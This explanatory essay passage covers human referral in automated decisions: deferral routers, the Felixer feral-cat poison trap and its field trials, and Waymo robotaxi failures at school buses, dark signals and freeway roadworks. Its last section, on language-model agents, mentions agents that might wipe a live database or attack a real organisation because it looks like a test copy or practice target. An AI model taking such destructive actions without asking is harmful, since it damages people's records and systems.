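The methods so far consider only the classifier, while *learning to defer* also accounts for the expert's mistakes. The developer trains a router, a program that sends each input to the machine or to one of several experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) defines the best choice as the one with the lowest total of expected loss from errors and the fee for consulting. Suppose the machine gets 10 per cent of a certain kind of picture wrong, and an expert gets 2 per cent wrong and charges a fee equivalent to 0.05 errors. The router should choose the expert, whose total is 0.07, over the machine, whose total is 0.10. If the fee were 0.09, the expert's total would be 0.11, and the router should choose the machine.

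In the toad example, an expert who called one frog in a hundred a toad was worse than no expert at all. A router could learn to stop consulting that expert about Sydney frogs. Montreuil and colleagues also let the router choose what extra information to get for the expert, because the same information may help one expert and be useless to another.

The training data must include the right answer and each expert's answer for every example, so that the router can estimate how often the machine and each expert are wrong. No such records exist for a species that nobody has seen, so the router has to rely on inputs that look similar. If the machine is excellent at identifying the known lookalike, the router will leave the new species to the machine too. The expert's record may also be misleading, since someone who is reliable on familiar species may never have seen the new one.

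### Calling the expert about anything unfamiliar

Réveillard and colleagues propose a more cautious approach for a system that starts with no examples. Each time an expert labels an input, the system stores that input as a point in a space of measurements. It classifies a new input by itself only when the input falls inside the region enclosed by points that share a label. Otherwise it refers the input to the expert, no matter how closely the input resembles a known class.

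In theory, this system never gives a wrong answer, provided that each class fills a region without dents or gaps, no two classes overlap, and the expert is always right. The drawback is that it may need to call the expert very often. The number of inputs it needs to learn the shape of the regions reliably can grow exponentially with the number of measurements. Ten measurements would take on the order of 20,000 inputs, and 50 would take more than a billion trillion. Neural networks commonly use hundreds of measurements. Réveillard and colleagues therefore also offer a looser version that guesses more often and can be wrong, which they tested on text questions rather than pictures.

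Even the strict version can misidentify a new moth if its measurements don't capture the detail that separates it from a known one. Pictures of the new moth can then fall inside the known moth's region, and the system will give it the known moth's name without alerting anyone. Catching this mistake would require checking some answers that look safe, as American laboratories do when they send a random 5 per cent of pig samples on to Plum Island.

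## The Felixer, a device that poisons feral cats without asking a human

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that squirts poison gel onto feral cats as they walk past, without a person first looking at a picture of the animal. The Australian company Thylation makes it. The gel contains 1080, a poison that land managers also put in baits for foxes and wild dogs. The cat swallows the gel when it licks its fur.

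*Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study* (Bettink, Townsend and Durack, 2023) reports that feral cats have contributed to 27 of Australia's 34 native mammal extinctions, and that one cat in the bush can kill 791 mammals, birds, reptiles and frogs in a year. But the places that most need protection from cats still have native mammals, and some of them look like cats to a simple sensor. These include quolls (spotted, meat-eating marsupials), Tasmanian devils (stockier relatives of quolls) and bettongs (small hopping marsupials).

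VespAI's stations can send a picture of a hornet to a person because nothing has to happen while the hornet feeds. A Felixer has no time to consult a person because it has to hit a walking cat on the flank with gel. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which a software fault delayed one shot by 60 milliseconds and the gel missed. People therefore decide beforehand where to put the device, how cautious to make it and whether to load the poison, and they review its photographs afterwards.

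### What makes it fire

*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) explains how the older units work. Four range-finding lasers point out of the box in a diamond pattern. The device fires only if an animal blocks the left and right beams at the same moment and at about the same distance, which indicates that it is roughly the right length and passing side-on. The animal must also pass below the top beam, block the bottom beam only as briefly as a walking cat's legs do, and move at about a cat's speed. A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its body probably blocks the bottom beam for too long.

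Newer units, starting with Model 3.2, add a camera and image-recognition software that work together with the lasers.

If an animal fails the test, the Felixer photographs it and doesn't fire. It does this both for an obvious non-cat, such as a kangaroo, and for a cat that approached at an awkward angle. The device abstains by sparing the animal and has no separate response for uncertain cases.

The Felixer can't refer a case to a human, so the toad rule reduces to a single threshold. Killing is better when the probability that the animal is a cat is above a/(a + b), where a is the loss from killing a native animal and b is the loss from sparing a cat. With the toad losses of 20 and 5, the threshold is 0.8. The older Felixers don't calculate a probability, but their operators can choose a "conservative" setting that requires more evidence than the "standard" one, which has much the same effect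 as raising the threshold.

A cat that the device spares may well walk past again the next night, so the loss from sparing it is the damage it does until then rather than over the rest of its life. If that reduced b from 5 to 1, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to about 0.95. A device that gets several chances at each cat should therefore spare more cats than one that gets a single chance.

### Trials without a mistake

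*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports a six-week trial of 20 armed units in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock at Arid Recovery, a reserve in the South Australian desert. The units fired 33 times, always at cats, and at none of the 1,024 other things that passed, which included bettongs, bilbies, birds and lizards. None of the 22 recognisable cats they fired at appeared on camera again, and the researchers estimated that nearly two-thirds of the cats in the paddock had died.

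The 1,024 passes included 30 by people and 201 by vehicles, according to *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023). Vehicles are easy to tell from cats, so not firing at them is little evidence of the device's accuracy. A second armed trial, on a Kangaroo Island farm, had a similar result. Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that six units fired at 13 of the 20 cats they encountered and at none of more than 1,300 other animals.

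In the Pilbara, in the north of Western Australia, the concern was that the device might poison the northern quoll, which is endangered, shaped somewhat like a cat and vulnerable to 1080. Dunlop, Birch and colleagues (2019), in *Felixer™ feral cat grooming trap trials in the presence of northern quolls*, ran three units at two sites in photo-only mode. In this mode the device holds no poison but records what it would have shot. In 1,305 photo events it classed no non-target animal as a target. Quolls passed 226 times. Cats passed 25 times, and the device classed them as targets 11 times.

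A device with a clean record can still have an error rate above zero. By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably no higher than 3/n. If the true rate is e, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 1,305 events without an error, the upper bound is 0.23 per cent.

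But 1,305 is too high a figure for n, because 27 per cent of the Pilbara pictures show no animal and others show people or cats. Excluding those leaves about 870 passes and raises the bound to 0.35 per cent. For northern quolls alone, the bound is 1.3 per cent. Euros, a kind of kangaroo, made up only about 1 per cent of events, or some 13 passes, so the data can't rule out an error rate of 20 per cent for them. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for rarer species, which are often the ones people most want to protect.

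The rule also assumes that the passes are independent. If ten quolls walked the same path night after night, 226 passes would mostly be evidence about those ten quolls. The better reason to trust the Pilbara result is that the quolls crossed only the bottom beam 99 per cent of the time. One euro came closer to causing a mistake. Its head and flank broke the left and right beams together, but were too far apart for a cat.

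Numbats are small, striped and endangered. Because they are rare in the wild, Wayne and colleagues set up two units with captive ones at Perth Zoo. They wanted at least 100 passes and recorded 793 in under a week with no errors, which puts an upper bound of about 0.4 per cent on the error rate. But the zoo presumably had few numbats, which would make the independence problem worse than in the wild.

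### Devils in Tasmania

Rickards and colleagues ran photo-only trials at nine field sites and two wildlife sanctuaries in Tasmania, and added quoll records from a reserve in New South Wales. They recorded 4,376 passes by vertebrates they could identify.

| Species | Passes | Share classed as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.10 per cent |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12 per cent |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.66 per cent |
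| Tasmanian pademelon (a small wallaby) | 329 | 1.82 per cent |
| Bennett's wallaby | 896 | about 1 per cent |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.19 per cent |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0 |

The device classed cats as targets in 48 per cent of their passes. It could tell cats from quolls but not from devils, which resemble cats in size, shape and gait. If devils and cats passed an armed unit equally often, about one shot in three would hit a devil. If devils passed ten times as often as cats, more than four shots in five would hit a devil.

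Nearly all these trials used a less cautious setting, and there were too few passes in conservative mode to show whether it would spare more devils. Rickards and colleagues concluded that the device was unsafe around devils without better recognition or careful timing and placement. They also asked for tests of the planned camera version on devils.

A devil shot by the Felixer would not necessarily die. One cartridge holds less poison than the dose that kills half of devils weighing 2.5 kilograms, about their weight when they leave their mothers. But a smaller dose can still cause seizures and retching, and may harm young in the pouch. A devil could also receive several doses, although only two of the 38 the researchers recognised in the wild turned up more than once.

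Mistakenly shooting a native animal with 1080 can kill it in one state but only frighten it in another. For an eastern grey kangaroo of about 27 kilograms, one cartridge holds a dose large enough to kill half the animals that receive it. Wayne and colleagues calculate that an average western grey kangaroo would need 238 cartridges to reach that level of risk. Many animals in Western Australia tolerate 1080 because some plants there naturally contain it.

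### The cats that get away

Pedler and colleagues ran the longest trial, using up to nine units over 30 months in Sturt National Park, in the desert of New South Wales. The units fired at 292 of 1,144 passing cats, with rates between 20.3 and 43.9 per cent depending on the model and setting. They also fired at eight red kangaroos, a euro, a greater bilby and a tumbleweed.

The paper reports that the device is 99.93 per cent accurate, but that figure includes thousands of vehicles, blowing debris and small rodents that were unlikely to be mistaken for cats. Wayne and colleagues tested older units in the jarrah forests of south-western Australia, using up to eight at a time in areas of about 14,000 hectares. The table compares the settings at both places. The forest figures are for units loaded with poison.

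| Place and setting | Passing cats classed as targets | Other animals classed as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sturt, conservative | 20 to 23 per cent | 0.41 per cent of kangaroos |
| Sturt, standard | 40 to 43 per cent | 2.25 per cent of kangaroos |
| Sturt, with camera | 44 per cent | none |
| Forest, conservative | 31 per cent | none of 2,110 |
| Forest, standard | 42 per cent | 0.43 per cent of 1,645 |

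At both places, the standard setting shot more cats and made more mistakes. In early trials, the Felixer targeted 77 or 82 per cent of passing cats. Pedler and colleagues think the later rates were lower because Thylation had since made the software more cautious. The device had few false alarms but low coverage, the same trade-off between risk and coverage that insect classifiers make.

The camera's results are encouraging, but they aren't yet good evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than the older models. It seems to avoid this trade-off, as it matched the standard setting on cats and made no mistakes, but the camera units ran for only 601 nights. The older models made 11 mistakes in about 4,700 nights. At that rate, they would have made one or two in 601 nights, with a one in four chance of making none.

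A low firing rate matters less if the same cats keep coming back. If a unit had a 31 per cent chance of firing on each pass, independently of the others, only a third of cats would survive three passes and about 2 per cent would survive ten. In photo-only trials on farms and reserves around Dryandra Woodland, in Western Australia, the units classed cats as targets in 347 of 826 passes. Many of the passes were by the same cats, so Bettink and colleagues expected that armed units would eventually have shot all of them.

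The armed trials in the forest were less successful. At the three sites using the conservative setting, the units eventually fired at between a third and two-thirds of the individual cats that passed. At the one site using the standard setting, they fired at every cat that passed, but only five did.

One reason is that some cats are harder to recognise on every pass. When a small young cat got into a fenced reserve at Sturt, a Felixer photographed it six times without firing, then fired on the seventh pass. The sensors may have been too high for it. The cat died 30 days after staff first detected it, long enough for an average feral cat to kill about 65 animals.

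Photo-only trials also overstate how well the device targets cats. In the forest, conservative units classed cats as targets in 52 per cent of passes without poison but only 31 per cent with it. Wayne and colleagues think this is because a cat that habitually walks past side-on counts as a success every night in a photo-only trial. An armed unit counts that cat only once before the poison kills it, and the cats that remain are harder to target.

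Some misses had nothing to do with the threshold. At the first forest site, 45 per cent of misses were due to cats moving too slowly, probably because they had noticed the researchers' own cameras next to the Felixer. After the researchers moved the cameras further away and hid the device better, slow movement caused only two of the next 60 misses. Changes like these let a unit shoot more cats without adding risk to native animals.

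A failed shot is worse than no shot because it can give the cat a reason to avoid Felixers. At Sturt, staff sometimes loaded too few cartridges, so the firing mechanism made a loud noise but released no gel. After this happened to one male cat wearing a satellite collar, no Felixer photographed him for nine months, although the collar showed that he had been near several. Another cat survived two shots from a faulty unit and a third from a different one, and died only after a fourth, two years after the first. The risk of a failed shot is another reason not to fire at a cat that is moving too fast to hit properly.

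Even when the Felixer kills cats, new ones can replace them. In the treated area at Sturt, cameras recorded less than half as much cat activity as in the adjacent untreated area. There was only one area of each kind, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. In the forest, cat activity fell significantly relative to a comparison site in only one of four trials.

### Photographs before poison

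Because nobody can check a shot as it happens, the Australian rules require a trial in advance. *Feral cat management tool*, guidance for land managers online in July 2026, says users must run a Felixer in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before they load any poison. They must not arm it if it wrongly classed more than 0.5 per cent of off-target animals as targets. Some states require a longer trial.

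Testing at each site is worthwhile because some errors come from the site, not the model, and tests elsewhere would miss them. In an early trial, a device classed tammar wallabies as targets in 21 of 218 passes because there was a rock in front of one of its sensors. But a site can change after the trial. The bilby at Sturt walked past a unit where staff had altered the ground in front of the sensors by dragging the track smooth to look for cat prints.

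The limit applies to the average error rate across all non-target animals. Wayne and colleagues quote the formula from the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), the national regulator, which divides false firings on all non-target animals by all non-target images. Suppose 1,000 non-target animals pass a unit, ten of them devils, and the device makes no mistakes with the other 990. At the Tasmanian error rate, it would class two or three of the ten devils as targets, about 0.2 per cent of the total, and the site would pass. Conformal prediction has the same weakness when a developer sets one cutoff for both common and rare classes.

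The forest trials show how much the result depends on which animals walk by. Near thickets full of tammar wallabies, the device made two errors in 133 passes, or 1.5 per cent, and would have failed. In more ordinary forest, it made two errors in 1,955 passes that counted towards the limit, or 0.1 per cent. A short trial at a quiet site can't really test the limit. With 133 passes, one error exceeds it, and no errors would be compatible with a true rate of more than 2 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 per cent takes about 600 passes without an error.

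The APVMA doesn't count errors on certain species that tolerate 1080 well, including the western grey kangaroo and the woylie, a kind of bettong. In photo-only trials on the standard setting, the forest units classed 1.01 per cent of non-target animals as targets, which is twice the limit, but only 0.19 per cent after the exemptions. The exemptions are a crude but sensible way to account for the harm an error does, since a woylie would need about 19 full doses to reach the level that kills half of woylies. Wayne and colleagues want the regulator to exempt two more species, both wallabies, on the same grounds.

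### Pets, lambs and scavengers

Pet cats are the hardest lookalike because they belong to the same species as feral cats, and a sensor that recognises cats can't tell whether one has an owner. Thylation addresses this with a Bluetooth collar tag that switches the device off for a minute whenever the tag comes within 30 metres. At Dryandra, the tags blocked all ten shots that the device would otherwise have recorded at two farm cats. But one of the cats lost its collar and tag, and a Felixer treats an untagged cat as feral. Bettink and colleagues recommend keeping pet cats in enclosures.

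In their trial, the researchers also found that the Felixer can mistake lambs for targets. In a pilot, they deliberately placed a unit where lambs would pass, and it classed eight of 683 sheep as targets, all of them lambs. They advise farmers to fence lambs away from the devices or use the devices at another time of year.

*Feral cat management tool* warns that old units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas, malleefowl (large ground-nesting birds), Cape Barren geese, small dogs and puppies. Small dogs are a particular concern because a fraction of a cartridge can kill them, whereas larger dogs usually break the top beam. The guidance says that the new cameras and the compulsory photo-only period significantly reduce these risks. At Dryandra, no unit classed a dog as a target in 181 passes, and the dogs included pugs and a chihuahua.

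Other objections concern the poison. Some Australians campaign to ban 1080. At Sturt, the collared cats that died stopped moving between one and a half and seven hours after the shot, and on Kangaroo Island one cat took more than 25 hours to die. The carcasses at Sturt lay in the open, where scavengers could eat them, and Pedler and colleagues say someone still needs to test how much poison remains in and on them. Wayne and colleagues found no sign that the device reduced fox numbers, and worried that it might be giving foxes doses too small to kill them. They suggest using the newer model's option not to target foxes.

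The device's developers and users reply mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. When managers at Sturt put out meat baits poisoned with 1080 for foxes and wild dogs, birds took 57.5 per cent of the baits and the foxes and dogs took none. In the jarrah forest, cats took 0.1 per cent of the baits meant for them and other animals took at least two-thirds. Leg-hold traps there caught 33 native animals and injured nearly half of them. The comparison is a strong answer to the complaint that Felixers endanger wildlife, but it doesn't address how the cats die.

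Many of these comparisons come from people with a stake in the device. John Read, who co-wrote the Arid Recovery, Pilbara, Tasmanian and Sturt studies, declares in the Tasmanian paper that he is chief executive of Thylation R&D, which develops and sells Felixers. The Pilbara report also lists him under the company's name. He reviewed the forest report but did not co-write it. His tie to the company is a reason to treat the results with care, but the Tasmanian paper published the device's worst result, and the forest and Dryandra trials, which had no author from the company, also found few errors with native animals.

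The APVMA registered the Felixer in late 2022. For years before that, researchers had needed special permits to arm one. The regulator's March 2023 leaflet gives the 0.5 per cent limit, as does the guidance online in 2026. Only trained and authorised people may load the poison, and they must warn the neighbours and put up signs. Some states restrict the device further. Where dingoes are protected, nobody may arm a unit near them while they are raising pups. The box holds 20 cartridges, but the regulator allows only ten at a time unless monthly visits are impractical. That also limits how many animals a faulty unit can shoot before somebody checks the photographs.

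## Driverless cars at stopped buses, dark signals and police roadblocks

When a Felixer doesn't fire, the animal simply walks on. A driverless car is already moving in traffic, so if it stops, another car may hit it or an ambulance may be unable to get past. Some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have driven on when they should have waited, and others have stood still when they should have gone. Both mistakes happened in ordinary situations that had a close lookalike.

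| What the car meets | Ordinary version | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped school bus | Warning signals off: pass with care | Red lights flashing or stop arm out: stay stopped |
| A dark traffic signal | Nobody directing traffic: treat it as a four-way stop | An officer directing traffic: follow the officer |
| An empty freeway lane | Open: use it | Closed for roadworks: keep out |
| Slow cars ahead | Normal traffic: overtake if there is room | Patrol cars holding traffic back: stay behind |

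### Proceed, slow, stop or ask

When a driverless car's software can't identify a hazard with confidence, the car can carry on, slow down, stop, or ask a person for help. Slowing down gives the sensors more time and is often right for both lookalikes, but it can be wrong for one of them. In May 2026 Waymo recalled software because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is enough for a puddle, but it doesn't keep a car out of deep water.

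If a car can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is the engineering standard J3016's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may leave traffic and park, or stop in its lane. The risk is "minimal" only compared with the other options at that moment, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a freeway could be in a minimal risk condition and still be in serious danger. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which means it has to manage such a stop without a human driver. Waiting at a bus or a junction is different, because the trip is meant to continue.

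The car can also contact a remote assistance agent. The same standard defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere while the car does the driving. An agent can answer a question about what the cameras show, suggest a route, or phone the emergency services. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

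A remote agent can't take over an emergency stop because the answer would come too late. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. The car therefore usually has to slow down or stop before it can wait for advice, and the risk of waiting depends on where it stops. Other drivers could hit a car stopped in traffic, whereas the usual harm from a movement standstill on a pig farm is lost money.

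### Passing stopped school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. The car crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, then passed the extended stop arm on the bus's other side.

A school bus can change from one that a car may pass to one it must stop for in a second or two, when the driver extends the stop arm. NHTSA's request to Waymo for information therefore covered any pass from the moment a bus began preparing to load or unload until it had finished, as well as any pass while the arm was out.

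Waymo explained the cause in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

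The cars failed mainly by following the wrong rule. They had recognised that they should yield to the bus, but a mistaken prediction about who needed to move triggered the anti-blocking rule, which took precedence over staying stopped. Each rule is sensible by itself. The anti-blocking rule had been in earlier versions of the software without causing this behaviour, so testing the old version would not have revealed the problem.

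Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a stopped bus. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles came after the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the earlier behaviour and no collisions.

By 24 November the Austin school district in Texas had listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. That day an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend operations, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead.

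### A correct question and a wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, after the repair, a Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop, and that it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

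Like a sentinel laboratory with a suspicious culture, the car paused, took the safer holding action and referred the question to a human agent. The public evidence shows that the agent answered wrongly, but not why. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't describe what the agent could see, how long the agent looked, or whether the car's software had already rated one answer as more likely. Investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

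The agent's wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting until the bus moved off or somebody corrected the answer. Like a laboratory's decision to rule out anthrax, a "No" ends the precautions. The NTSB doesn't mention a second check on the agent's answer. The car could have waited until its cameras no longer detected a stop arm, whatever the agent replied, but it would have been stuck if the cameras had mistaken a fixed sign for an arm, and getting cars out of such situations is one reason to have agents.

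The agent wasn't alone in getting this wrong, as five other vehicles passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it. Education Week (2026) also reports that some school security videos show human drivers passing buses alongside automated vehicles. This doesn't excuse the car, but it is relevant to whether a human driver would have stopped.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 repair had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Austin had already reached 19 by late November 2025, so we can't tell from these totals how many came later. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026)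 reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but an illegal pass leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it, and schools close for the summer.

Apart from the January case, the cause of the later incidents isn't known. It could be the old rule, a failure to recognise the signals, or more wrong answers from agents. Each cause would need a different fix. For example, training on more pictures of buses wouldn't stop agents from answering too quickly.

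### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed some answers. The waiting cars added to the existing congestion.

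A small increase in requests can do this if it takes the total above what the staff can answer. Suppose ten agents each spend half a minute on a request, so together they handle 20 a minute. On a normal day ten requests arrive each minute, and few cars wait long. If the outage raises that to 30, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour the queue holds 300 requests, and a car joining it will wait 15 minutes. The real queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be standing still.

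The toad rule gave each referral a fixed penalty, c. For a stationary car, the penalty grows with every minute of waiting. Suppose a mistake at a dark junction carries a penalty of 100, each minute of blocking the road adds 1, and going has a 2 per cent chance of being a mistake. The expected penalty for going is then 2. The penalty for asking is 0.5 if the answer takes half a minute and 15 if it takes a quarter of an hour, so asking is the worse choice if the wait is longer than two minutes. A rule based only on the car's uncertainty will send the request however long the wait.

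A referral system that can handle many separate doubts over a month may still fail when one event raises the same doubt everywhere at once. Public health laboratories had this problem in late 2001, when many people sent them suspicious powder at the same time. Waymo acknowledges that it adopted its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages, but the fleet had since grown too large for them.

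Some stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary at Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology. Somebody may have to free one car before the next can move, which is hard to arrange if remote staff deal with each car separately.

As the outage continued, city officials asked residents to stay off the roads. Waymo suspended its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in batches. This in effect replaced separate decisions at each junction with one decision for the whole fleet.

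Afterwards Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews, but it did not announce more agents. Information about an outage lowers the probability that a signal that looks dark is really lit. Suppose that on an ordinary day one in five such signals is lit, but glare hides the light from the camera. Asking an agent may then be worthwhile. In a blackout the proportion may be one in 200, and the same picture no longer justifies asking.

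The extra information can't show whether an officer is directing traffic at a particular junction, as police were doing in San Francisco that day, and it may be out of date when the power returns. A car that relied on it too heavily could treat a working signal as a dead one, much as laboratories in New York relied too heavily on which virus was familiar locally when they interpreted the antibodies.

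According to Waymo, this episode was a slow referral caused by a rule designed for a smaller fleet. Nothing in its account suggests that the cars mistook dark signals for something else. Waymo didn't publish how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited, or what made them uncertain, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the requests were worth sending.

### Closed freeway lanes

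Waymo's cars were having problems on freeways months before California's ban. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when cars entered roadworks. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into closed lanes, all on 18 May.

Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the roadworks. The first cause is a wrong rule and the second is a misclassification, but it is unclear how many cars made each mistake. The Phoenix cars, at least, did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, a car may have moved into an empty lane to avoid a hazard in its own, which would have been a good decision if the empty lane had been open to traffic.

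Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, and began letting them return on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising roadworks and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it *might* be in a construction zone. The company gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered one.

The repair didn't stop the incursions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The autumn total of 11 in about 40 days is close to the spring total of 13 in a similar period. The repair may still have helped, because the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part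 of the spring.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the autumn incursions happened together on 5 November, when cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day a Waymo car came up behind police creating a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars drive slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

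A system that looks for slow vehicles and free space could mistake a rolling roadblock for ordinary slow traffic with a gap beside it. That may have happened here, but the public accounts don't establish it. The software could have failed to recognise the patrol cars, or recognised them but lacked a suitable rule for a moving roadblock. It is also unclear whether the car requested help from an agent, or whether an answer could have arrived in time.

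On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

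At the end of November Waymo issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and because there was no repair yet, the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software. California's restriction will last until the company fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and no return date had been announced by early December.

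Keeping the cars off freeways is also a form of abstention, applied to a type of road instead of a single image. It reduces coverage because some trips become slower, but it doesn't depend on a car detecting its own uncertainty. That matters because a car that confidently enters a closed lane won't stop or ask for help. The ban also avoids the problem of finding a safe place to stop at 65 miles an hour.

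Austin's schools had asked Waymo for a similar restriction by time of day, and Waymo refused, although it had chosen to take its cars off freeways in the spring. Its public filings don't explain why it treated the two restrictions differently. One possible reason is that a car can usually avoid a freeway by taking another route, whereas a halt at school times would have closed the service in the city for part of every school day.

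### Why a good average doesn't settle it

In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, replacing every Waymo car with a human driver would injure more people, which is a good argument against banning the cars altogether.

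The analysis is much weaker evidence about what driverless cars do at a stopped school bus. The recalls over school buses and closed lanes report no collisions, so those mistakes added no injuries to the average. The analysis also ends in June, before the autumn's freeway incidents.

Even if such mistakes had hurt people, the average would hardly have changed. Suppose that comparable human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 270, and Waymo's cars, with 82 per cent fewer, would have about 49. If two more Waymo cars had each hit a child getting off a bus, the total would rise to 51 and the reduction would fall to 81 per cent.

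None of the 11 entries into closed lanes led to a collision, but that record is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 24 per cent per entry, assuming the entries were independent. They probably weren't, because 15 of the 24 incursions that Waymo reported for the spring and autumn happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so several can misread the same set of cones in one night. Shared software also means that one good repair can correct the whole fleet, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do.

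Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall. That rate is a more useful comparison than injury crashes per mile because it concerns the same situation. But the recall report doesn't give the rate or the number of school buses at which Waymo's cars waited correctly. Readers therefore can't tell whether the twelve citations came from a few hundred encounters, which would be a poor record, or a hundred thousand, which would be a fairly good one.

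## Language-model agents deciding whether to stop and ask

Other drivers can run into a driverless car that stops in traffic, but a software agent that stops usually just loses some time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The agents in this section run on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Because a pause usually does so little damage, it makes sense for an agent to ask before any action that might cause serious harm. Developers have found this hard, partly because of how they train the models and partly because people stop reading the questions.

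Some lookalikes that agents meet are nearly exact copies. Programmers often keep a test copy of a database that has the same tables and accepts the same commands as the live one. Wiping the test copy is routine, but the same command run on the live database can destroy a company's records. Security teams build practice systems for agents to break into, but the same steps at a real organisation would harm people who never agreed to take part. A researcher who wants to fix a program's flaws can also ask an agent to find them in exactly the same words as an attacker who wants to exploit them.

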